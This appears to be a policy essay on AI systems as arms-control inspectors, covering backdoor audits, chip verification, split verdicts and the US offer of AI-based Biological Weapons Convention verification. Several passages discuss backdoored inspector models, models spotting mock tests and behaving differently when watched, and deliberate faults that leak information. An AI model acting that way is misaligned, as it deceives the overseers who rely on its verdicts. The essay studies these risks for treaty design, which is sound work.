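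In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A rival would therefore have good reason to insist on studying an inspector's parameters and training data. But the hidden objective affected the model's behaviour in many situations, so it was probably easier to find than a backdoor triggered by a single signal. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists backdoor detection as an open research question.

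Models also often suspect they are being tested. An inspector that recognised a mock laboratory could behave well there but differently in a real one.

If the model suspected a test just as often during real inspections, it could not use that suspicion to judge when cheating was safe. But the two states could not easily measure how often this happened at real sites, because the inspector erases its reasoning after each real inspection. They might do better to mix mock laboratories with real ones, using records realistic enough that even the people running the machine could not tell them apart.

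The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of models before their release, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In September 2026 the head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told a US Senate subcommittee that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). He was talking about models that deceive people in pursuit of their own goals, rather than models with planted backdoors, but an auditor looking for a backdoor would use many of the same tools.

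### When the auditor is behind

A state that is behind in AI would have to audit the leader's AI inspector with weaker tools than the leader used to build it. The leader could run its best tests on a doctored model and adjust it until it passed before handing it over, and the weaker state would not know which of those tests it lacked.

China is already uneasy about American models it cannot examine. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promotes open AI to the rest of the world but privately fears Mythos, a closed model it cannot access. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone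 of using either model against China. Still, his ministry would probably have a say in whether a later model from the same companies could read the records of Chinese laboratories.

Despite the American lead, China has AI models that can help find serious security flaws. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that they helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers.

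Checking a discovery can also be much easier than making it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result, a subtler gain in speed, is harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem was stated correctly.

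A backdoor is like the HAWK attack in this respect. If American auditors found one, Chinese engineers could confirm it by giving the model the trigger and watching the verdict change. But if the auditors reported finding nothing, the engineers could not repeat a search that needed better tools than theirs.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A leader in AI may also hold secrets about weaknesses in cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed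 to withstand quantum computers.

The statement does not name the affected algorithms. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms. Public-key algorithms include the usual digital signatures, so the weaknesses may affect those, but nobody outside a small group can say whether they do.

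Withholding the details is a reasonable way to protect the public while organisations replace their software, but it also gives a rival reason to doubt cryptographic checks as well as AI ones. An AI inspector would use signatures to show that a verdict is genuine and came from the agreed program, and commitments to show that nobody has altered the records. If the United States could secretly forge the signatures, an inspector on American soil could run one program while attesting to another, and every Chinese check would still pass.

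Chinese officials cannot rule this out, or confirm that the newer standards are safe from the same attacks, because the people giving that assurance also hold the evidence. The assurance may well be true, but accepting it requires the kind of trust that cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the American government and the two companies coordinating their statements to calm public fears. A rival could reasonably conclude that American companies and their government act together on national security. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* already accounts for this by treating each government and all its companies as a single opponent.

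Some evidence suggests that Anthropic does not serve only American intelligence. It published the July attacks, and days before the joint statement it also published work that weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A company that served only American intelligence would have had reason to keep quiet about any flaw in standards that other countries might adopt. Otto reports that this work gives no practical way to break the two standards, though it left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The joint statement says the withheld weaknesses are unrelated. But a rival still cannot tell how much remains unpublished.

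Perry's plan for warhead records combines an American cryptographic standard with a Russian one, so that a commitment stays secure as long as either standard remains unbroken. The combination offers less protection if one side's AI may have broken both.

Treaty designers could instead choose who bears the risk. A commitment has to hide a record and also prevent its maker from changing it later. Cryptographers have shown that it can do either one, but not both, against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For both sets of commitments, the two states could give the unconditional guarantee to the weaker side. The United States could then neither read China's records from its commitments nor alter its own commitments, however good its code-breakers were. It would be relying on China not having broken the underlying mathematics, which the United States, as the stronger side, is better placed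 to judge. It would still be taking a risk, because China could store the American commitments and read them years later if it caught up.

### Opening up the training

One remedy for distrust of the model is to publish its parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can examine them. Researchers in China and elsewhere could then study the inspector for years before a treaty relied on it. They would have the access that helped three of the teams in Anthropic's experiment, but they might still miss a well-hidden backdoor. Publishing the parameters would also let a cheat practise deceiving the model at home.

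Reproducible training goes further by having the rival repeat the training itself. The builder hands over the data, the code and the random numbers it used, and the rival checks whether it gets exactly the same parameters. A match shows that the builder added nothing outside the declared process. The rival would need enough chips for a second training run and a way to keep small differences in how chips do arithmetic from changing the result.

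Repeating only randomly chosen segments of the training, as Baker and colleagues describe, would cost less. If 1 percent of the segments were false, 300 checks would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. But a single false segment among 100,000 would escape 300 checks 99.7 percent of the time. Even if the whole training were repeated and matched, the builder could have hidden a few harmful documents among the billions in the training data.

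The two states could also train the inspector together, as the Chinese warhead study proposed for its small network. Each could veto the other's documents, or they could accept only material published before the talks began. But nobody can read all the text used to train a general-purpose model, so each side would depend on automatic tools to search the other's contributions. The state ahead in AI would also have to show its rival how it trains its models, and that knowledge may be worth more than many of the secrets the inspector is supposed to protect.

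The weaker side could also supply the model. If China built the inspector, perhaps from one of the open models it promotes, American auditors would examine it with better tools than China has. They still could not be certain of finding a backdoor, because Goldwasser's proof does not depend on which side has the better technology. A weaker model might also miss violations, and China would know the model's blind spots and could prepare its own records to exploit them. The United States would have to let a Chinese model read files in its weapons laboratories, though it could keep the machine in an American enclosure.

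### Machines that only one side has to trust

The chips need checking too. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that distrusts the chip's designer must confirm that the finished chip matches the design and that the design contains no backdoor. Laboratories can strip a chip and scan it layer by layer under a microscope, but a modern chip has up to 100 layers and the process destroys it.

States can get around the destruction by ordering several identical machines and choosing among them at random. Suppose the United States delivers 20. China picks one for inspections and one to take apart, and stores the rest. If the Americans had doctored ten, the chance that China would use a doctored machine and take apart a clean one would be about 26 percent. If China took apart ten machines instead of one, the Americans' best chance of success would fall to 5 percent, achieved by doctoring only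 one.

These figures assume that taking a machine apart always exposes the tampering. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts, and the change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Choosing machines at random doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model, since all 20 machines would hold the same parameters.

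The overview recommends that researchers largely give up trying to build advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. It notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It proposes placing at least three computers inside the host's data centre, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party. The computers would come from different suppliers and connect to the outside only through controlled links.

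Optical cables would carry the same records to all three computers. The cables would branch at passive splitters, the simplest of which are strands of glass fused together, so both sides could check them under a microscope. Each computer would run the agreed analysis and compare its results with the others', and nothing would leave the room unless the results matched. A state would need to trust only its own computer, the cables and the splitters.

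Comparing results from three computers would protect against a doctored chip, because a false result from one would not match the others. But if all three ran the same AI inspector with the same backdoor, they would all give the same false answer. The design also relies on cryptographic commitments to show that the host has supplied the original records, so the doubts about cryptography still apply.

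Baker and colleagues add protection by combining methods that would fail for different reasons. They propose six layers for checking agreements on large-scale AI:

- security features built into the AI chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

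They suggest simple, open designs for the added devices, which both sides would vet and perhaps develop together, with random samples taken apart. They judge that a state could probably get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The last three layers need little new technology, and a backdoor in an AI inspector would not affect them. But these layers depend on people who know about a violation, and AI may let a secret project run with fewer staff. Interviews and espionage would also bring back much of the intrusion that an AI inspector was meant to avoid.

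### When one inspector says yes and the other says no

Each state could also bring its own inspector and run it on the same sealed records. The host would keep the foreign model in an enclosure and limit its output, but would not have to establish whether it was honest. Of all the remedies, this one best avoids the problem of auditing a rival's model. The state with weaker AI would still be at some disadvantage, because its rival could use better AI to prepare false records that the weaker model would accept.

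The two states would then need a rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inspections involve a real violation. Suppose also that each inspector detects 95 percent of violations, wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant sites, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule for accusing the host | Violations caught, out of 10 | Honest sites accused, out of 990 | What one dishonest inspector could do |
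|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two inspectors says "no" | Almost 10 | 97 | Accuse any site |
| Both inspectors say "no" | 9 | 2 or 3 | Protect any site |
| At least two of three say "no" | 9.9 | 7 | Tip the balance when the other two disagree |

The first rule allows an accusation based on the inspecting side's model alone, and the second lets the host's model block any accusation. Majority voting among three models does better on these figures, but if the two rivals' models always favored their own side, the third model would decide every case. Both governments would have to trust its builder, and few countries outside the United States and China could build one good enough. The real error rates would also be worse if the models were trained on much of the same text and so made the same mistakes.

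Suppose the American inspector approves an American vaccine laboratory and the Chinese inspector rejects it. If neither inspector was rigged, the error rates above imply that they would disagree in about 95 of 1,000 inspections, and only about one of those would involve a real violation. That 1 percent is the same as the rate among all inspections, so the disagreement alone would not be evidence that the laboratory was cheating. If the American model had a backdoor that made it approve every American site, they would disagree in about 59 of the 1,000 inspections, and nine or ten of those would involve real violations. China could not tell from a single disagreement whether the American model had such a backdoor.

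The two sides could learn more without releasing any records. They could first run each model on the other side's computer. If either model's output changed, a computer would be faulty or doctored. If the outputs stayed the same, the system could show each model the passage that had decided the other's verdict. The American model might have overlooked three missing months in the notebooks, or the Chinese model might have missed a note about a flood. A model that kept approving the laboratory after seeing plain evidence of a violation would be suspect, and the two sides could test it with similar evidence in a mock laboratory.

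A state might also make its inspector disagree on purpose, as a signal. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* warns that each deliberate fault can leak one bit, and proposes that the parties agree to limit the number of faults. Such a limit works when all the computers run the same program, because they should almost never disagree. But two different models checking 200 sites every month would disagree by mistake about 228 times a year, which would easily hide a few deliberate signals.

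If the split remained, the governments would have to decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues list the inspecting side's options after an ambiguous finding in order of severity: asking for clarification, investigating the particular point, demanding more intrusive checks in a narrow area, demanding a temporary halt to the computers involved, or imposing partial penalties. The overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says only that a disagreement triggers an investigation, and treats the form of that investigation as an open and partly political question. The two states would need to agree on the form before the first inspection, because after a split verdict each would know which rule favoured it.

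## How governments respond to an inspector offered by a rival

No government is known to have offered a rival a working AI inspector. The nearest evidence of how a rival would respond comes from the kinds of inspectors that governments have accepted, and from an American promise in 2025 to develop an AI system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Who has done the inspecting

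*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements by who carries them out. The agreements come from a database covering 1959 to 2015, kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 arrangements, or 95 percent. In agreements among more states, the parties do so in 53 percent of arrangements, a body created by the treaty does the work in 26 percent, and an existing outside body does it in 21 percent.

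*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) explains the difference partly by the number of members. Two states can arrange to visit each other, but the nearly 190 members of the Biological Weapons Convention form more than 17,000 pairs. The paper adds that a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That may be why international bodies handle 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections but only about a fifth of all arrangements.

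Both analyses are simple counts that came out of a two-day online workshop. One treaty can contribute several arrangements, so a few Soviet-American treaties probably account for much of the 95 percent. The database covers only agreements that states reached, so it leaves out any inspectors they turned down. It classifies arrangements by who inspects rather than by who built the equipment.

Arms inspectors usually work either for their own government or for an international body that answers to all its members. Under the 1987 missile treaty, each government relied on its own people. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. An AI inspector that one member built for everybody would fit neither pattern. If China accepted an American system, it would depend on a rival's inspector even when China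 was the one inspecting. The UN commission in Iraq relied on American equipment in a similar way, and American intelligence took advantage of it.

An international body might struggle to hire the engineers to build its own AI inspector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The body might have to license a model from one of those companies, and a rival of the company's government would then doubt the model as much as if that government had supplied it.

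### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971, the Soviet Union still opposed on-site inspection. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not insist on inspection. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto.

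Biological weapons are also difficult to inspect for. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the treaty's meetings, explains that the Biological Weapons Convention rests on a "general purpose criterion". This forbids everything relevant to the treaty unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, but it means an inspector can't simply look for items on a list. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible for this reason.

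In the 1990s the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance. The draft would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories. It would also have created an inspectorate to visit some of these at random and investigate suspected violations. Hosts could have limited what visitors saw. In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, rejected the draft. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

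Most of the business information belonged to drug companies, whose American trade association had opposed routine visits. A production method or an unusual strain of microbe can be very valuable to a competitor, and an inspector might learn about either by walking through a plant.

Some of the defence secrets became public six weeks later. The New York Times reported that American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to find out how easily somebody else could do it, and had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said this research was defensive and therefore legal. Foreign inspectors might have disagreed, and an AI inspector would also have had to judge whether the research was defensive.

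Mahley's two complaints are hard to resolve together, because visitors who see less of a company's secrets are also less likely to catch a cheat. An AI inspector that did not leak would resolve the complaint about secrets, but it would also have to distinguish a weapons programme from vaccine research to resolve the one about effectiveness.

The protocol talks ended in 2001, and the members did not take up verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Arms Control Today (2024) counts Russia's 2022 accusations that the United States and Ukraine were working on biological weapons among the events that led them to do so.

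### What the United States has offered

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage on biological weapons took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The White House and the State Department published no accompanying plan.

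The same passage blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the Covid pandemic. The Trench reads this as a reference to the theory that the virus came from a laboratory, which in practice means a Chinese one. The offer came with an accusation against China, one of the countries whose cooperation such a system would most need.

A month later the promise was broader and vaguer. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) invited others to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation, but did not describe any of the tools.

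The fullest account came on 15 December 2025, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), promised a discussion that would begin with the question "What exactly is AI?" According to The Trench, DiNanno said AI could strengthen the convention and "possibly support eventual verification measures". He listed several uses:

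- helping governments fill in and improve the reports they exchange about their laboratories;
- flagging research that might be dangerous;
- monitoring supply chains, detecting biological incidents early and tracing who was responsible;
- screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a criminal can't buy the ingredients of a weapon.

DiNanno returned to verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The American speakers avoided an NGO representative's questions about how AI could be prepared for verification, how anyone would ensure that it worked and how to maintain confidence in it.

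These tools could be useful, but they would mostly use published research, commercial data or information that a government had chosen to supply. Nothing on DiNanno's list would require a Chinese or Russian laboratory to let an American model read its confidential notebooks. The plan so far does not include an inspector, so the objection that inspection is intrusive hardly arises.

The United States seems to have published no technical design since then. The daily reports from the working group's sessions in February and August 2026 record no American proposal for an AI system, though delegates did much of their bargaining in private.

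According to the reports, the United States argued in February that verification should cover only Articles I and II of the convention, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected, and some wanted it to cover Article X as well, under which members are supposed to share biological technology for peaceful use. A country that cannot buy laboratory equipment because of export controls may care more about that article than about inspections.

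Delegates also disagreed about whether verification measures should be legally binding. Some said that no voluntary system could be effective, while others thought that binding and voluntary measures could work together. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). If accepting an AI inspector were voluntary, a state with something to hide could decline.

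By the end of August the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. The report would set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification, so even full agreement would not produce an inspector soon. The last scheduled session begins on 7 December 2026, and any member can block the result.

### How other governments answered

Russia gave the warmest reply. Asked about the speech two days later, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said, "The initiative itself is brilliant," according to TASS's *US President Trump’s initiative to halt bioweapons development 'is brilliant'*. He said Russia was ready to take part in "this process of the global rejection of biological weapons" and that it would be better to document the initiative "at an international level". Antonov, reporting for Reuters, translated "global rejection" as "general renunciation".

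Peskov did not say that Russia would let an American model inspect anything. He committed Russia to renouncing biological weapons, which it had already formally done by joining the convention half a century earlier. He may have meant to include the AI system when he praised "the initiative", and some outlets took his words as support for it. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, presented them as a comment on the use of AI to check compliance, and Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, called them an immediate endorsement of the proposal.

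His request for an international document could mean that Russia wanted a say in the rules, or that it was politely putting off a decision. Russia's conduct in Geneva was less welcoming than his words. On the day of the American event, Russia's procedural objections cut the annual meeting of the treaty's members from three days to one (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). Russia had raised the same objections in the two previous years, so they were probably not a reaction to the AI plan.

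In the 2026 sessions Russia pressed members to consider its proposal that states report on their military laboratories abroad. This requirement would mainly expose the United States, which Russia accuses of running such laboratories near Russian borders. If Russia accepted an AI inspector, it would probably want the inspector to begin with those laboratories.

China does not appear to have answered the offer directly. A month after Trump's speech, Ambassador Shen Jian told the disarmament committee that humanity had a common interest in eliminating biological weapons completely, and called for "inclusive and shared benefits" from scientific progress (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, 2025). China has long wanted a legally binding protocol and has blamed the United States for blocking one. It can therefore support verification in general without accepting an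 American AI inspector.

Other governments have said little about AI, but their demands in Geneva suggest how they might treat an American system. In August India proposed that any verification arrangement should work in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". An inspector that one member built and updated, and the others could not examine, would have trouble meeting that standard. Iran submitted the only government working paper before the August session opened, and it called for a ban on attacking peaceful medical and biological facilities. A government that fears such attacks would want to know who could see an inspector's list of its laboratories.

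The clearest welcome came from outside government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, called the attention from a head of state "a welcome and timely move" and the use of advanced technology "a promising step". In a statement for civil society groups, Lentzos (2025) of King's College London said that renewed interest in verification, including with AI, brought "both opportunity and responsibility". *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, also described the plan as promising but warned that somebody could modify the same algorithms to subvert the treaty and the AI monitoring it. A Chinese official could raise the same concern about the United States.

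### Opening or empty promise

Before the December event, Fluegel urged diplomats to stop criticizing the technical idea and use the political opportunity. The United States had resisted verification for decades, and its president had now publicly asked for it. Fluegel agreed that AI would not solve the treaty's verification problem, but he thought a president interested in American AI and in making deals might support the convention if it offered him both. Members could ask for American AI tools to help poorer countries with medical research and their treaty reports.

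Fluegel suggests presenting the plan as a chance to export American technology. This is a sensible way to win over Washington, but it could put off its rivals. A Chinese official who already suspected that the inspector would serve American interests would take the sales pitch as confirmation.

The Trench was more sceptical. Its author had waited until the December meeting to comment because he expected a working paper or an official explanation, and afterwards he compared himself to Oliver Twist asking for more gruel. CBW Events took a middle position. It reported that many aspects were unresolved, but that DiNanno's attendance showed how much political attention the subject was getting.

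The Trench's view of the AI system has held up better. More than a year after the speech, there is still no design for another government to accept or reject. Fluegel warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already shrinking. His broader hope is harder to judge, because the working group made real progress in 2026 but there is no clear sign that Trump's speech contributed. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) links the August progress to bargaining in smaller groups.

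### When China is the supplier

Scientists at a Chinese state laboratory designed a neural network for checking warheads, but China does not appear to have offered it to the United States. There were hardly any talks in which it could have done so, because Beijing suspended its nuclear arms control discussions with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The South China Morning Post, as relayed by TASS, suggested that the technology might have a place in future arms control talks.

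No official American response to the device is known. American scientists have cited the Chinese study, but they do not speak for their government. The design exists only in simulation, so official silence does not amount to a refusal.

A dispute in Geneva is a small but clearer example of how the United States treats something with a Chinese name. Tianjin University developed the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists, with Johns Hopkins University in the United States and an international network of science academies. An earlier draft of the working group's report would have endorsed the guidelines. By August 2026 China was prepared to accept "acknowledge" instead, Iran suggested "take note", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence.

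The Americans may have had reasons unrelated to the guidelines' origin, and a sentence in a report is a minor matter. But the guidelines give nobody access to a laboratory, and an American university helped write them. A Chinese-built AI inspector that read the files of American weapons laboratories would probably meet much stronger resistance.

### If one state is far ahead in AI

The 2025 offer is weak evidence about what would happen if the United States, with a large lead in AI, offered a finished inspector. Russia and China were responding to a vague promise, so their answers do not show that they would refuse a finished machine. Peskov's praise does not show that Russia would accept one, either. A government can praise a ban without committing to anything, but to accept an inspector it has to decide which files the model may read and what happens if the model answers "no".

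A rival's large lead in AI would change a government's decision in ways that past agreements cannot show. The two powers that inspected each other's missile factories could each train their own inspectors and understand the other side's instruments. A state far behind in AI would be less able to do either. It might also worry about what the rival would do with the inspector's verdict. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making banned weapons. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) gives this as an extreme example of how hard it is to judge such plants from a distance. An AI inspector that read the factory's records might have prevented the mistake, but only if the Sudanese government had trusted the country that supplied it.

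The American lead in AI could also make the offer of an inspector look threatening. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, argues that leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. If the United States shuts China out of advanced AI, Chinese leaders may take that as a threat and begin to suspect American intentions about biological weapons too. They might then see an American AI inspector as another use of the technology they had been denied.

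A weaker state might accept an imperfect inspector because it feared the alternatives more. Iraq admitted UN inspectors after losing a war, although it then obstructed them for years. Shared fear might work better than pressure. Lewis points out that American and Soviet leaders began making serious agreements after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both. He thinks China and Russia are currently unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously with the United States, and that China might join talks mainly to slow American progress.

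The United States could learn more about how rivals would respond by making an offer that put its own secrets at risk. In a modern version of the one-sided visits that Shearer proposed, it would give Chinese and Russian engineers its AI inspector to examine, run the inspector first on American biodefence laboratories, and send the engineers the verdicts. The Chinese and Russian governments would then have a real machine to judge. American officials, who rejected visits in 2001 partly to protect defence and business secrets, would have to decide whether they trusted the inspector with those secrets.
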